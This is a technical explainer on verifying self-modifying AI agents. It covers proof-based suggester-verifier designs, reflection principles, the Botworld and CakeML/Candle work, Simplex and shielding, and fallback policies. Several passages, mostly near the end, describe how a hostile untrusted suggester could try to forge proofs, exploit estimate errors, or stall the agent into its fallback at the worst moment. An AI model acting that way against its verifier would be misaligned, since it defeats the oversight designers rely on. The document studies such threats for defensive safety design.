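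An endless sequence that works for every kind of statement would be better, but no program can list one made up of sound theories. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes how far such sequences can go. A program can list an endless sequence that also covers statements such as "every alarm eventually gets an answer". But Walsh and Fedor Pakhomov had already proved that no program can list one that covers statements such as "from some night on, the greenhouse never freezes" if the theories are right about such statements. The reflection condition in the 2014 argument covers statements of every form, so no endless sequence of sound theories that a program can list satisfies it at each step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence does satisfy it, so its theories had to be unsound.

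### Leaving the number of updates open

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented another method, called model polymorphism, for systems that can replace every part of themselves. It resembles the ladder from T7 to T0, but nobody has to choose its height in advance.

Their reflection principle for HOL assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, and the successor cannot use the same assumption in its own proofs. If there are two such cardinals, one larger than the other, the parent can rely on a successor that assumes one. With three, it can rely on a successor that assumes two. Model polymorphism replaces these numbers with a variable, t. To install an update v, the system needs a proof in HOL of this theorem:

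For every t, if there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals, then v is safe for t updates.

"Safe for t updates" means v and any later versions it permits will behave safely through the next t updates. The safety property could be that the system never overwrites a certain file.

Suppose there are three nested cardinals and the original system has a proof of the theorem for v. The system uses up one cardinal to get from "this theorem has a proof" to the theorem's conclusion, so it can conclude that v is safe for two updates. Installing v is also an update, so the original system is safe for three. The same calculation works for any other number of cardinals, because each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to prove safe.

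The required theorem is the same for every version, so no version has to adopt a weaker theory. But the designers have to believe that t nested cardinals exist for every t. This would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinite size. Fallenstein and Kumar note that set theorists fairly often assume that a Mahlo cardinal exists, though this is a surprising assumption for a software update to depend on.

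The method suits properties that one can check update by update. It is less clear how to use the method for a goal such as eventually pressing a button, because an agent could fail to achieve that goal without having failed by any particular update.

### Approving a faster checker

An agent that just wants a faster checker can approve one by proving that the new checker accepts a sentence only if the old checker would accept some proof of it. This statement compares two programs and does not claim that anything they accept is true, so the agent needs no reflection principle.

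For example, suppose the old checker allows only modus ponens. A new one also allows a direct step from "A", "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" to "C", which takes two steps in the old checker. We can turn any proof for the new checker into a proof for the old one by adding the line "B" wherever the proof skips it. The two checkers therefore accept the same theorems, but proofs for the new one can be shorter.

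Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his doctorate at the University of Texas, grew out of a simple checker in this way. Davis used the first checker, A, to verify that a more powerful checker, B, accepts only formulas that A also accepts. He then used B to verify the same about C, and so on. The last checker is a full theorem prover that can, among other things, simplify formulas with rewrite rules, split a goal into cases and prove statements by induction (Davis 2009, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*).

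Davis used the finished prover to find the proofs about B, C and the rest, and had it write them in a format A could check. The prover was in effect the suggester for its own approval. It was far too complicated to trust without evidence, but it only had to find the proofs, which the simple checker then verified.

The chain is no more reliable than its starting point. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis therefore used HOL4 to verify Milawa's 2,000-line Lisp kernel. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel's code follows it. They combined these proofs with an earlier verification of a system that runs Lisp programs on x86 processors, so the final theorem also covers the machine code.

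A suggester-verifier agent could replace its checker in the same way, but it would need an additional rule, because the theorem about the two checkers doesn't involve expected utility and so isn't the target theorem. The designers would have to let the verifier switch to a new checker whenever it has a valid proof that the new checker accepts only proposals that the old one accepts. The guarantee still holds after the switch, since every proposal that the new checker accepts has a proof in T. The designers rely on T being right about the two programs, but they were already relying on T to be sound.

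The agent can gain speed this way, but no new theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a looser rule, which requires a proof that everything a new checker accepts is true. This would allow stronger theories but bring back the need for a reflection principle.

The evidence is mixed on how much the extra speed helps. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 survey in which Harrison found no evidence that methods like Milawa's had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof feasible, though some speed-ups were significant. They add that a later library for such methods was instrumental in verifying the four-color theorem.

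A new suggester needs even less justification than a new checker. The two-case argument holds for every suggester, so the designers could let the suggester rewrite itself without proof. The 2014 model does not allow this, because it treats every change to the agent's code as an action that needs a proof. If it were allowed, a bad rewrite could make the agent miss improvements but not do worse than its fallback policy. This assumes that the suggester stays isolated and cannot alter the verifier, the time limits or the fallback policy.

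### Keeping one verifier for ever

Designers could go further and let the agent change anything except its verifier. Every later version would then act only on proofs that the original verifier had accepted.

Fallenstein and Kumar describe this option for an operating system that can replace itself. An update needs a proof that it will behave safely until the next replacement. The system also compares the text of the old and new programs to confirm that the update either leaves the replacement mechanism and its proof checker unchanged or removes the mechanism. People still have to establish that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the theorems of its logic are true, but only once.

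This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the agent only has to show that a successor will not act without an accepted proof, which it could already show in the failed argument. The designers use their belief that T is sound to supply the missing step from "has a proof" to "is true".

The rule has to protect the fallback policy too. Suppose the greenhouse agent adopts a successor with the same verifier but a different fallback, turning the heater off, which has an expected utility of 0.10. The verifier would then accept a proposal worth 0.20, although the original fallback was worth 0.50.

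One can object that such an agent values a procedure instead of a result. It would approve a successor that followed the procedure but never found a useful proposal, and refuse one with a better verifier, however much good that successor could do. If the original verifier had a bug, the agent would preserve the bug, because its rule doesn't refer to the verifier's purpose.

The reply is that the procedure limits the agent's actions without replacing its goal. Each ordinary action still needs a proof about EU, which does concern results. The agent also doesn't need to understand why its verifier is reliable. This seems right as far as safety goes, since the two-case argument doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its verifier. But the agent would lose flexibility. It could never move to a stronger theory, and people outside the system would have to correct any mistake in the verifier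 or in the definition of EU.

The rule could also hinder larger changes. Fallenstein and Soares expected that a self-improving AI might eventually spread over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent. It's unclear what "keep the same verifier" would mean for such a system.

A fixed verifier also doesn't help the agent make plans that depend on its own later decisions. Suppose insulating the greenhouse is worthwhile only if later versions of the agent use the heater sensibly. The agent can prove that these versions will act only on accepted proofs, but it can't prove that their actions will be at least as good as the fallback, so it can't use their good judgment as a reason to install the insulation. The endless sequence of theories allows this kind of reasoning for goals of the right form.

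### When the installation may fail

The agent also has to prove that the successor it has chosen will end up in control. Soares studied this with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from each thing to the things it directly affects. An agent is a point in the graph that turns observations into actions. It builds a successor by making another point behave as an agent.

Soares first assumes that the agent can prove its chosen program will end up at that point with probability 1. Such a proof is possible in Botworld, which Soares turns into a graph with points for every square, robot and processor step. Realistic environments rarely allow one, because parts break and other agents may try to install their own programs.

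Soares then drops this assumption and relies on the fallback condition, which includes the risk of a failed installation. Suppose the old fallback has a utility of 0.50, the new one 0.60 and a failed installation 0.20. If the installation works with probability 0.9, the expected utility is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56, so the condition holds. With a probability of 0.7, the expected utility is 0.48, and the agent can't use this argument to approve the successor. The probability must be at least 0.75. If the agent can't prove anything about what happens after a failed installation, it can count failure as 0, the lowest possible utility. The probability must then be at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

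The agent thus no longer needs complete control over its surroundings, but it still needs a proof about the probability of failure, and that proof depends on how the designers defined the environment. Soares leaves the reflection condition unchanged, so this result has to be combined with one of the methods for dealing with the theories.

### Expected utility instead of proof

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport (2025) drop the demand for proof. They ask whether an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs would ever prefer to modify itself. They cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

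The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they do what they would have wanted to commit to before making their observations. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and the other two assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behavior. An agent that would rewrite itself to turn the heater down tomorrow could then do equally well by turning it down tomorrow without the rewrite, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

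This proof is short, but it applies to an agent that works out its response to every possible observation in advance. This goes against the Vingean principle, so the three researchers turn to an older version, UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time.

UDT 1.0 has trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice will be red with probability 0.8, red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, and green has 0.2 × $10 = $2. If it holds this belief in both rounds, it presses red twice and gets $5 instead of $10. This weakness gives the agent a good reason to rewrite itself.

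Their main theorem excludes such cases. It states that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth the same as an action that looks identical from outside, combined with the agent choosing the forced response anyway.
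- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects the response that its maximization picks to be worth at least as much as the best specific response it could name.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, considered alone, is also the best one in combination with its best ordinary action now.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

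Suppose the agent considers rewriting itself tonight so that it must choose heater setting 3 if the morning is cold. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as leaving its code alone and choosing setting 3 in the morning. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects at least as much from whatever setting the maximization picks. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure imply that it will choose that setting anyway, so it gains nothing by forcing setting 3.

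The agent can follow this reasoning without knowing which setting it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a very strong assumption. Demski and the others compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they consider this almost a violation of the principle. The proof also needs an agent that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities, and they do not work out how such an agent would avoid the paradoxes of self-reference. They present their theorems as sketches.

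The theorem also addresses a different problem from the one a suggester-verifier agent faces. It shows when an agent has no motive to change, but it assumes an agent that already finds the best action according to its beliefs and so would gain nothing from a faster search. An agent with limited computing time often has a reason to upgrade, and the theorem gives it no way to tell a good upgrade from a bad one. The model has no untrusted part either, so the theorem offers no protection against a hostile suggester that looks for errors in the agent's estimates.

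## Has anyone built such an agent?

Some small programs already follow the accept-or-fall-back rule. Amin's interpreter, for example, accepts only extensions that come with a proof. It is much harder to build an agent that designs a successor, proves it safe, and then turns itself into that successor. Ramana Kumar and Benya Fallenstein tried to build one between 2015 and 2017 in a simulated world called Botworld. They completed much of the groundwork but not the agent.

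The researchers went beyond the mathematics because, as MIRI explains, few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself. If they had worked only on the theory, they might have misjudged where the engineering difficulties would lie.

### A world of robots

Soares and Fallenstein built Botworld in early 2014, and Soares posted a version of the code, *Illiterate Botworld* (2014), that April. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update together, each based on its own contents and its neighbors'. A cell is either a wall or a square that can hold any number of robots and items. Every robot contains a small computer. Robots can build other robots from parts, take them apart, and read or change their programs.

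*Exploring Botworld* describes an update to the code that split each time step into two phases. In the environment phase, the world carries out the robots' commands, unless they conflict. In the computation phase, each robot's program runs for a fixed number of operations and leaves a command for the next step. When the game ends, a player scores the value of the items carried by any robots in the player's home square, even if the player's original robot has not survived.

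Most formal models put the agent outside its world, so only its outputs matter. In Botworld, its program matters too. Suppose a robot with a prize inspects its visitors and rewards only those running the program "do nothing ever". A visitor that works out that it should do nothing, and then does nothing, gets no prize because it is still running the program that worked this out. To get the prize, it has to replace its own program. A suggester-verifier robot can propose this because its actions include choosing what program to run next.

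Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build a Botworld robot that can rewrite itself into a provably safe robot of the same architecture. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot never gets destroyed. The designers could then also require a minimum utility and gradually raise it.

They wrote Botworld's rules in HOL as a function that turns each state of the world into the next, and gave the robots programs in CakeML. To compare two possible actions, they used a state with a hole in it, where the robot's next action and program would go. If h fills the hole and works out what happens, and u is the utility of the result, Kumar and Fallenstein can state the target theorem as u(h(proposal)) ≥ u(h(default)). The robot's program has four steps:

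```
robot(observation):
    default = run the fallback program
    proposal, theorem = run suggester(observation, default)
    check that theorem states "u(h(proposal)) ≥ u(h(default))"
    write the proposal if the check succeeds, or else the default
```

Both the default and the proposal consist of an action and the program to run next. The third step can be simple if the suggester works inside an LCF-style prover such as Candle, because only the kernel can create theorems there and the robot just has to check that it has received the right one.

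### Putting HOL inside HOL

The robot also needs a way to infer "this is safe" from "my successor has a proof that this is safe". Fallenstein and Kumar built software for this step in the HOL4 prover in 2015. The software uses two copies of the same logic. Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4 itself uses. Inner HOL is a description of that logic within outer HOL, where formulas and proofs are data.

For example, take the formula "for every number t, 0 ≠ t + 1". The software proves in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves this formula, then 0 really does differ from t + 1 for every t. The argument has three parts:

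1. By an earlier theorem, whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model, meaning every way of giving its symbols meanings that make the axioms true.
2. The software constructs one particular model, in which the inner "0" stands for a copy of the outer 0, the inner "+ 1" for a copy of the outer function, and so on. It works through the formula from its smallest parts upwards, proving at each stage that the inner expression has the same meaning as the outer one.
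3. If inner HOL proves the formula, it is therefore true in this model, and so it is true in outer HOL.

The first part was already available, so most of the new work went into the second. About 1,800 lines of code automate the second part.

The software can prove a theorem of this kind even for a false formula. For "0 = 1", the theorem amounts to the claim that inner HOL is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem outer HOL can prove it only with an extra assumption.

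The assumption concerns the size of the model. The model needs a collection of sets, µ, that has room for copies of all the objects the formula mentions. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of µ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which means three things:

- µ is uncountable, so it is larger than the set of whole numbers.
- If a set is smaller than µ, the set of all its subsets is smaller than µ too.
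- Combining fewer than µ sets, each smaller than µ, always gives a set smaller than µ.

The usual ways of building larger sets therefore cannot reach µ from below. The assumption is stronger than a model of HOL requires. Fallenstein and Kumar chose it because set theorists have studied it closely, which gives people more reason to trust it than a list of conditions written just for this model.

The implementation also ran into difficulties that weren't obvious from the theory. According to MIRI, the most important came from polymorphism, which allows a single HOL definition to apply to many types of object. A definition of "list", for example, covers lists of numbers, lists of truth values and lists of lists. The model has to give each version its own meaning, so Fallenstein and Kumar cover only the finitely many versions that the formula uses. They also label each copied object with its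 type to keep objects of different types distinct.

### Why one reflection principle is not enough

The successor can't use this principle to trust a successor of its own, because its proofs aren't allowed to assume that the cardinal µ is strongly inaccessible. Moving the assumption into the formula, so that the successor must prove "if µ is strongly inaccessible, then my update is safe", doesn't help. The software requires everything the formula mentions to fit inside µ, and this formula mentions µ, so the theorem would hold only if µ were smaller than itself, which is impossible.

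The formula could instead mention a smaller collection, ν, but then each further generation needs another cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore used the same software to implement model polymorphism, which leaves the number of cardinals unspecified.

### What was missing in 2017

The next step was to use these tools in an agent. *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016) describes the project for its funder, the Future of Life Institute, and lists a recommended grant of $36,750. The work went slowly, and in comments released by Open Philanthropy, MIRI blamed "a number of rough edges in HOL".

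Kumar and Fallenstein reported on their progress in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California:

| Part | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| CakeML, with a verified compiler | Finished |
| Software that translates definitions from HOL into CakeML, with proofs | Finished |
| Candle, the verified theorem prover | In progress |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
| Botworld's rules in HOL | Finished |
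| Design of the suggester-verifier robot | Finished |
| Proof that the robot works correctly | Partial |

They listed a GitHub repository called Botworld.HOL and a draft report among their results, and described two main difficulties.

One difficulty was how to run the suggester. A robot that can replace its suggester should be able to store the suggester's code as data and run it when needed. CakeML had no verified way to do this, so Kumar and Fallenstein inserted the suggester's code directly into the robot's program. They would have preferred an instruction that runs any code it is given, but defining and verifying one was still a research problem.

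The other was the amount of material in each proof. The suggester has to prove a theorem about Botworld, so its theory has to define Botworld, the utility function and the machinery of model polymorphism. These definitions already existed in outer HOL, but the suggester needed its own copies in the logic used by Candle. The 2015 reflection software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. If it grew with the square of that number, for instance, ten times as many definitions would take a hundred times as long.

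Kumar and Fallenstein had started on another version that treats as many of the definitions as possible as axioms. This should save work for the software, but someone then has to check that the axioms are true.

They concluded in their talk that a self-improving Botworld robot looked possible but would take more effort than they had expected. Kumar estimated 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the prerequisites. Most of that earlier work went into general tools, such as CakeML, that are useful for many other purposes. The recommended grant comes to about $9,200 for each of the 4 person-years Kumar estimated. Even though Botworld is a very simple world with exactly known rules, building the robot would still have taken years of expert work.

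MIRI was already turning to other topics. MIRI (2016) said the project had taught it a lot about "implementation snags", but it had seen no major theoretical breakthrough in the area since Fallenstein developed model polymorphism in late 2012. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), its main results on reflective reasoning that year concerned logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Kumar also came to see these as a possible answer to the problem of self-reference. Looking back in a Future of Life Institute article, he called trying to prove a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking. He said the team had built much of the infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype agent would require.

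### Running code that arrives later

Kumar and others have since solved the problem of running the suggester. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, 2023) extends CakeML with an instruction called Eval, which lets a running program compile new source code, place the resulting machine code in memory after its own, and run it. The old and new code can call each other.

The proof was the hard part. The CakeML compiler translates a program through eight intermediate languages, and its correctness proof has to define what the program means in each. But a program that uses Eval will run a block of bytes that did not exist when it started. To give these bytes a meaning, the researchers imagined a list, fixed in advance, of every source program that Eval will receive. Whenever new bytes are about to run, the language definition takes the next program on the list and requires that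 it compile to exactly those bytes. Running the bytes is then defined as running that program. The list is used only in the proof, not when the program runs on a real computer.

This took more than 450 sets of changes to the CakeML project, which added about 58,000 lines and deleted about 40,000, though some of these were revisions of the project's own earlier work. Candle, finished in 2022, depends on Eval. Loading Candle's basic library uses Eval 4,356 times and takes 98 seconds, compared with 75 seconds for HOL Light, which is not verified in this way.

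An agent could now accept a suggester as text and run it inside Candle. The system checks the types of new code before running it, and Candle adds further checks to protect its kernel, so a hostile suggester could not forge a theorem. Sewell and colleagues list some limits. Eval works only on Linux with one family of processors, and the proof doesn't cover the processor's caches or memory permissions. The system also never frees the memory used by new code, so an agent that kept loading new suggesters would eventually run out of memory, which stops a CakeML program. A robot controlled by that agent could then no longer take its fallback action, so something outside the program would have to restart it or act in its place.

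Eval does nothing about the other difficulty from 2017, the slow copying of definitions. CakeML now lists Candle among its less active projects.

### One developer's version

The most ambitious recent attempt is emberian's *svenvs*, a 2026 code repository that builds on HOL4, CakeML and Candle. An untrusted program, which can be a language model, proposes actions and changes to the system. A gate lets a proposal through only if it comes with a proof the program can't forge.

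The gate requires that the operator can always bring the system back to a state called "home", whereas a suggester-verifier agent's target theorem says that an action is at least as good as a default. The untrusted program may rewrite the mechanism that brings the system home if it proves that the new mechanism is no weaker and still meets a deadline. This safety property is far easier to specify than expected utility, and for a finite system an algorithm can decide whether it holds. But people still have to define "home" correctly, and a system that does nothing useful can satisfy the property.

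emberian separates what the project has proved from what it has run or assumed:

| Status | Main items |
|---|---|
| Proved in HOL4 alone | The gate's rules for policies and specifications, and the guarantee that the operator can bring the system home |
| Proved about the real CakeML and Candle | One changed rule of inference is sound, an unlimited series of optimizations stays sound, and loading new code preserves the code already running |
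| Run | A program adds a rule that it has proved safe to its own code and uses it, and the gate checks each action of a small language model with its safeguards removed |
| Proved but not run | Replacing Candle's kernel or the CakeML compiler while the system is running |
| Assumed | A sound kernel can approve a successor with a stronger logic |

The project's automatic checks cover only the theorems in the first row. After each change to the code, they prove those theorems again from a clean copy and search for "cheat", a HOL4 command that accepts a statement without a proof. Confirming the other results requires a computer with CakeML and Candle built. The search for "cheat" can't detect an assumption that a theorem states openly as a condition, so the project can truthfully claim "zero cheat tactics" and still depend on the last row.

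According to the description at the top of the repository, which is broader than the table, the gate controls every self-modification, including upgrades to the proof checker. Nobody has yet run such an upgrade, partly because Candle prevents user code from altering its kernel. This stops a hostile suggester from forging theorems, but it also stops the system from upgrading its kernel from inside. A separate host program would have to recompile the system, move it and restart it.

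The proofs about optimization need no reflection principle. Like Milawa, the system can adopt a differently built checker if it proves that the new one is sound by the standards of the old. It faces the Löbian obstacle only when the new checker uses a stronger logic, a step that emberian assumes.

emberian attributes the gap to a lack of processor time and memory, and says that the missing theorem would follow from the library in *hol-reflection*. This is the software that Fallenstein and Kumar wrote in 2015 and that proved too slow for Botworld two years later. The explanation is plausible, since their paper already contains a reflection principle of the right kind. But the principle itself assumes that large cardinals exist, so a faster computer would only replace emberian's assumption with that one.

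## What should the agent do when no proof arrives?

The agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as its fallback policy, so the guarantee is weak if the fallback is poor. The simplest fallback is to do nothing, which makes sense when an error would lose much more than a success would gain. In an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper, the agent earns $20 for changing a register correctly, earns $0 for doing nothing, and loses $1,000 for making an error.

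Suppose the agent has no proof but thinks it would succeed with probability 0.95. Trying has an expected value of 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $1,000 = −$31, so the agent should leave the register alone. Trying is worthwhile only if the probability of success is above 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. By doing nothing, the agent gives up at most $20 and avoids risking $1,000. The register doesn't change in the meantime, so the agent's position gets no worse while it waits for a proof.

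### When doing nothing is unsafe

A train keeps moving if its controller does nothing. A nuclear reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. For machines like these, "do nothing" could mean sending no command, repeating the last command or cutting the power, and the results could be very different.

Sometimes no fixed fallback action is safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 liters flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 liters flow in when the inlet valve is open. The tank may overflow if the valve stays open and run dry if it stays closed, so the fallback has to depend on the water level.

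The fallback also has to act early. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Up to 6 liters could flow in during that time, so opening the valve at 94 liters could fill the tank, and the controller must not open it when the tank holds more than 93 liters. The tank could also lose 3 liters before a closed valve may open again, so when the level gets low, the controller keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 liters.

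### Staying where a simple controller can recover

Control engineers deal with this problem by keeping a system in states from which a simple, trusted controller can still recover. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design, called Simplex, in 2001. It switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second (Crenshaw, 2008). According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha concluded that reliability depends more on a simple, reliable core than on several different versions of the software.

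*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated, unverified program tries to sort a list before a timer runs out. If it finishes in time, a simple check tests whether the list is in order. If the program is late or wrong, a slow but verified bubble sort program sorts the list instead. The fast program may rearrange the items but can't change, add or delete any. Without this rule, it could corrupt the list, and bubble sort would then sort the wrong items.

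Physical systems are harder to protect because nobody can undo a command that has already moved a train or an aircraft. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can recover. It accepts all other commands, even if nobody can tell whether they are correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which normally flies under its own sophisticated control software. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which were over 25 years old and well understood. The newer software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the older controller can handle.

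Alshiekh and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They place a "shield" between the learner and its environment. To build it, they treat control as a game and compute all the states from which the controller can avoid danger forever, against any moves their model allows the environment to make. The shield lets an action through only if every possible result is one of these states, and otherwise substitutes a safe action.

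The game for the water tank had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. In a simulated driving task, a learner with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. The shield needs a model of which actions could lead to danger. The researchers regard this requirement as the shield's main drawback and as unavoidable.

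### A braking example

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. Suppose it can brake at 1 m/s² or accelerate at 0.5 m/s², and chooses between them every 2 seconds. Its fallback is to brake. Stopping from speed v at braking rate B takes v²/(2B) meters. The train may accelerate only if, after 2 seconds of acceleration, it could still stop before that point.

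| Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to brake now | Distance needed to accelerate for 2 seconds and then brake | What the train may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 20 m/s | 200 m | 41 + 220.5 = 261.5 m | Accelerate or brake |
| 259 m | 21 m/s | 220.5 m | 43 + 242 = 285 m | Brake only |

If the train accelerates once and then brakes, it stops with 38.5 meters to spare. A check that covered only the next 2 seconds would have let the train accelerate again, since it would still have been 216 meters from the end. But at 22 m/s it would have needed 242 meters to stop, so it would have overrun the end by 26 meters.

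Feng and colleagues prove in advance that a train following this rule always stops in time. While the train runs, its computer only has to do the arithmetic in the table, so it doesn't need a new proof every 2 seconds.

The fourth column works like the fallback condition for successors, because accelerating has to be safe even if the train only brakes afterwards.

The rule also depends on how well the fallback works. If the brakes slow the train at only 0.8 m/s², it needs about 276 meters to stop from 21 m/s and overruns by about 17 meters. The designers could assume the weaker brakes from the start, but then the train could not accelerate even once, because that would take about 317 meters.

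To make the shield less cautious, Feng and colleagues let it learn during operation. Their "adaptive" shields use measurements to narrow down unknown quantities, such as how a train responds to its controls or how steep the track is. Measurements contain errors, so the designers set a limit on the total probability that these estimates lead to an unsafe state. In one experiment the limit was 1 in 1,000, and in the others it was 1 in 10 million for each training episode. The learner may choose which measurements to combine, but only before seeing their values, so that it can't pick the ones that happen to allow bolder actions.

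They tested this in simulation. The scores below measure how well each learner did its task after training, and the last column gives the average number of crashes.

| Task | Score with no shield | Score with a fixed shield | Score with an adaptive shield | Crashes in training with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on irregular tracks with accurate sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
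| Train on more regular tracks with noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94.3 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Learners with either kind of shield never crashed, as expected from the proofs, since the simulations matched the models behind the shields. The fixed shields greatly lowered the learners' task scores, and the adaptive shields recovered most or all of the loss. With a fixed shield, the robot could not learn to cross the river, because it had no safe way to use what it saw of the bridge.

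Recent work on Simplex tries to improve the fallback. The region certified for the safe controller limits what the main controller may do, so Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge that region by switching between several safe controllers (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). Adhikary and Dey (2026) design backup controllers that recover by a deadline and from as large a region as possible (*Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*). They say earlier designs typically guaranteed recovery only eventually, and from a small region.

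### How good should the fallback be?

In a suggester-verifier agent, a better fallback leaves the suggester less freedom, because every proposal has to match the fallback's expected utility. In Simplex, a better fallback has the opposite effect and lets the untrusted controller do more, just as stronger brakes let a train go faster.

If the fallback is very poor, such as turning off the greenhouse heater, almost any suggestion can pass. Doing nothing sometimes sets a higher standard. On a scale where the $1,000 penalty is 0 and the $20 reward is 1, leaving the register alone is worth about 0.98.

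A better fallback improves the agent's guarantee but can still make the result worse. Suppose the designers replace the greenhouse's fixed heater setting, worth 0.50, with a thermostat program worth 0.70. Proposals worth 0.60 no longer pass, which is no loss because the agent uses the thermostat instead. But if a proposal is worth 0.80 and the suggester can prove only that it is worth at least 0.65, the proposal passes against the fixed setting and fails against the thermostat. The agent then gets 0.70 with the thermostat as its fallback, when it would have got 0.80 with the fixed setting.

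A complicated fallback makes proofs harder too. Unless the proposal and the fallback have parts that cancel, the suggester has to prove a lower bound on the proposal's value and an upper bound on the fallback's. If it can prove that the proposal's value is at least 0.75 but only that the thermostat's is at most 0.78, it has no proof that the proposal is better. A simple fallback is therefore useful because people can check that it is safe and the suggester can prove things about it.

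The designers don't have to find the best fallback at the start, because each successor's fallback must be at least as good as its parent's. For example, a greenhouse agent could start with a fallback worth 0.50, then move to one worth 0.60 and later to one worth 0.70, and each change would raise the standard for new proposals. Similarly, Sha notes that replacing bubble sort with a faster verified program raises the sorting system's guaranteed performance.

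However, this requirement compares averages. Suppose mild and cold nights are equally likely, and the old fallback is worth 0.50 on both. A new one worth 0.80 on mild nights and 0.30 on cold ones averages 0.55, so it qualifies, even though it is worse on cold nights, when the plants are most at risk. A series of such changes could leave the agent with a fallback that usually works well but fails in emergencies. The designers could prevent this by requiring the new fallback to be at least as good as the old one after every possible observation.

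Improving the fallback policy need not run into the Löbian obstacle. We can compare what would happen if the agent followed only the old policy from then on with what would happen if it followed only the new one. Both policies are ordinary programs that don't act on proofs, so even an agent that keeps the same verifier forever could improve its fallback, if its designers add a rule that allows this.

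### A suggester that stays silent

A suggester can force the agent to use its fallback at any time by returning an error or an invalid proof, or by missing the time limit. Designers should therefore assume that the fallback may run at the worst moment, or at every step, as it did with Zhou and colleagues' attacker.

A hostile suggester could also use acceptable proposals to put the agent in the most dangerous position before it stops sending them. For example, it might speed the train up as much as the rule allows and then send nothing more. The train would still stop in time, because the rule already assumes that it may have to brake from then on. But designers who tested a fallback only in situations the current suggester creates could miss dangers that another suggester would expose. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the aim as a safety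 case that still holds after someone retrains or replaces the untrusted part. It warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems doesn't achieve this.

Switching back and forth can be dangerous too. If the tank's fallback were "close the valve", a suggester could open the valve and stop responding a second later, and closing it then would break the three-second rule. The shield avoids this by tracking recent changes to the valve. Adhikary and Dey similarly restrict when their system may switch between backup controllers, because switching between controllers that are each stable can briefly make a system unstable.

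If a fallback is safe but not useful, a suggester that returns nothing can make the whole agent useless. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that developers should report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside how often it collides, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not much use. In its design, the robot first tries to brake safely, then to reverse to a recent position where it had an acceptable action, then to search again among more candidates, and finally it asks a person to take over.

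Letting the suggester send several proposals can reduce accidental use of the fallback. Alshiekh and colleagues let their learner rank its preferred actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In one test with a moving obstacle, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. A suggester could send an ambitious proposal and a less ambitious one, each with its own proof, so that a mistake in the first proof need not trigger the fallback.

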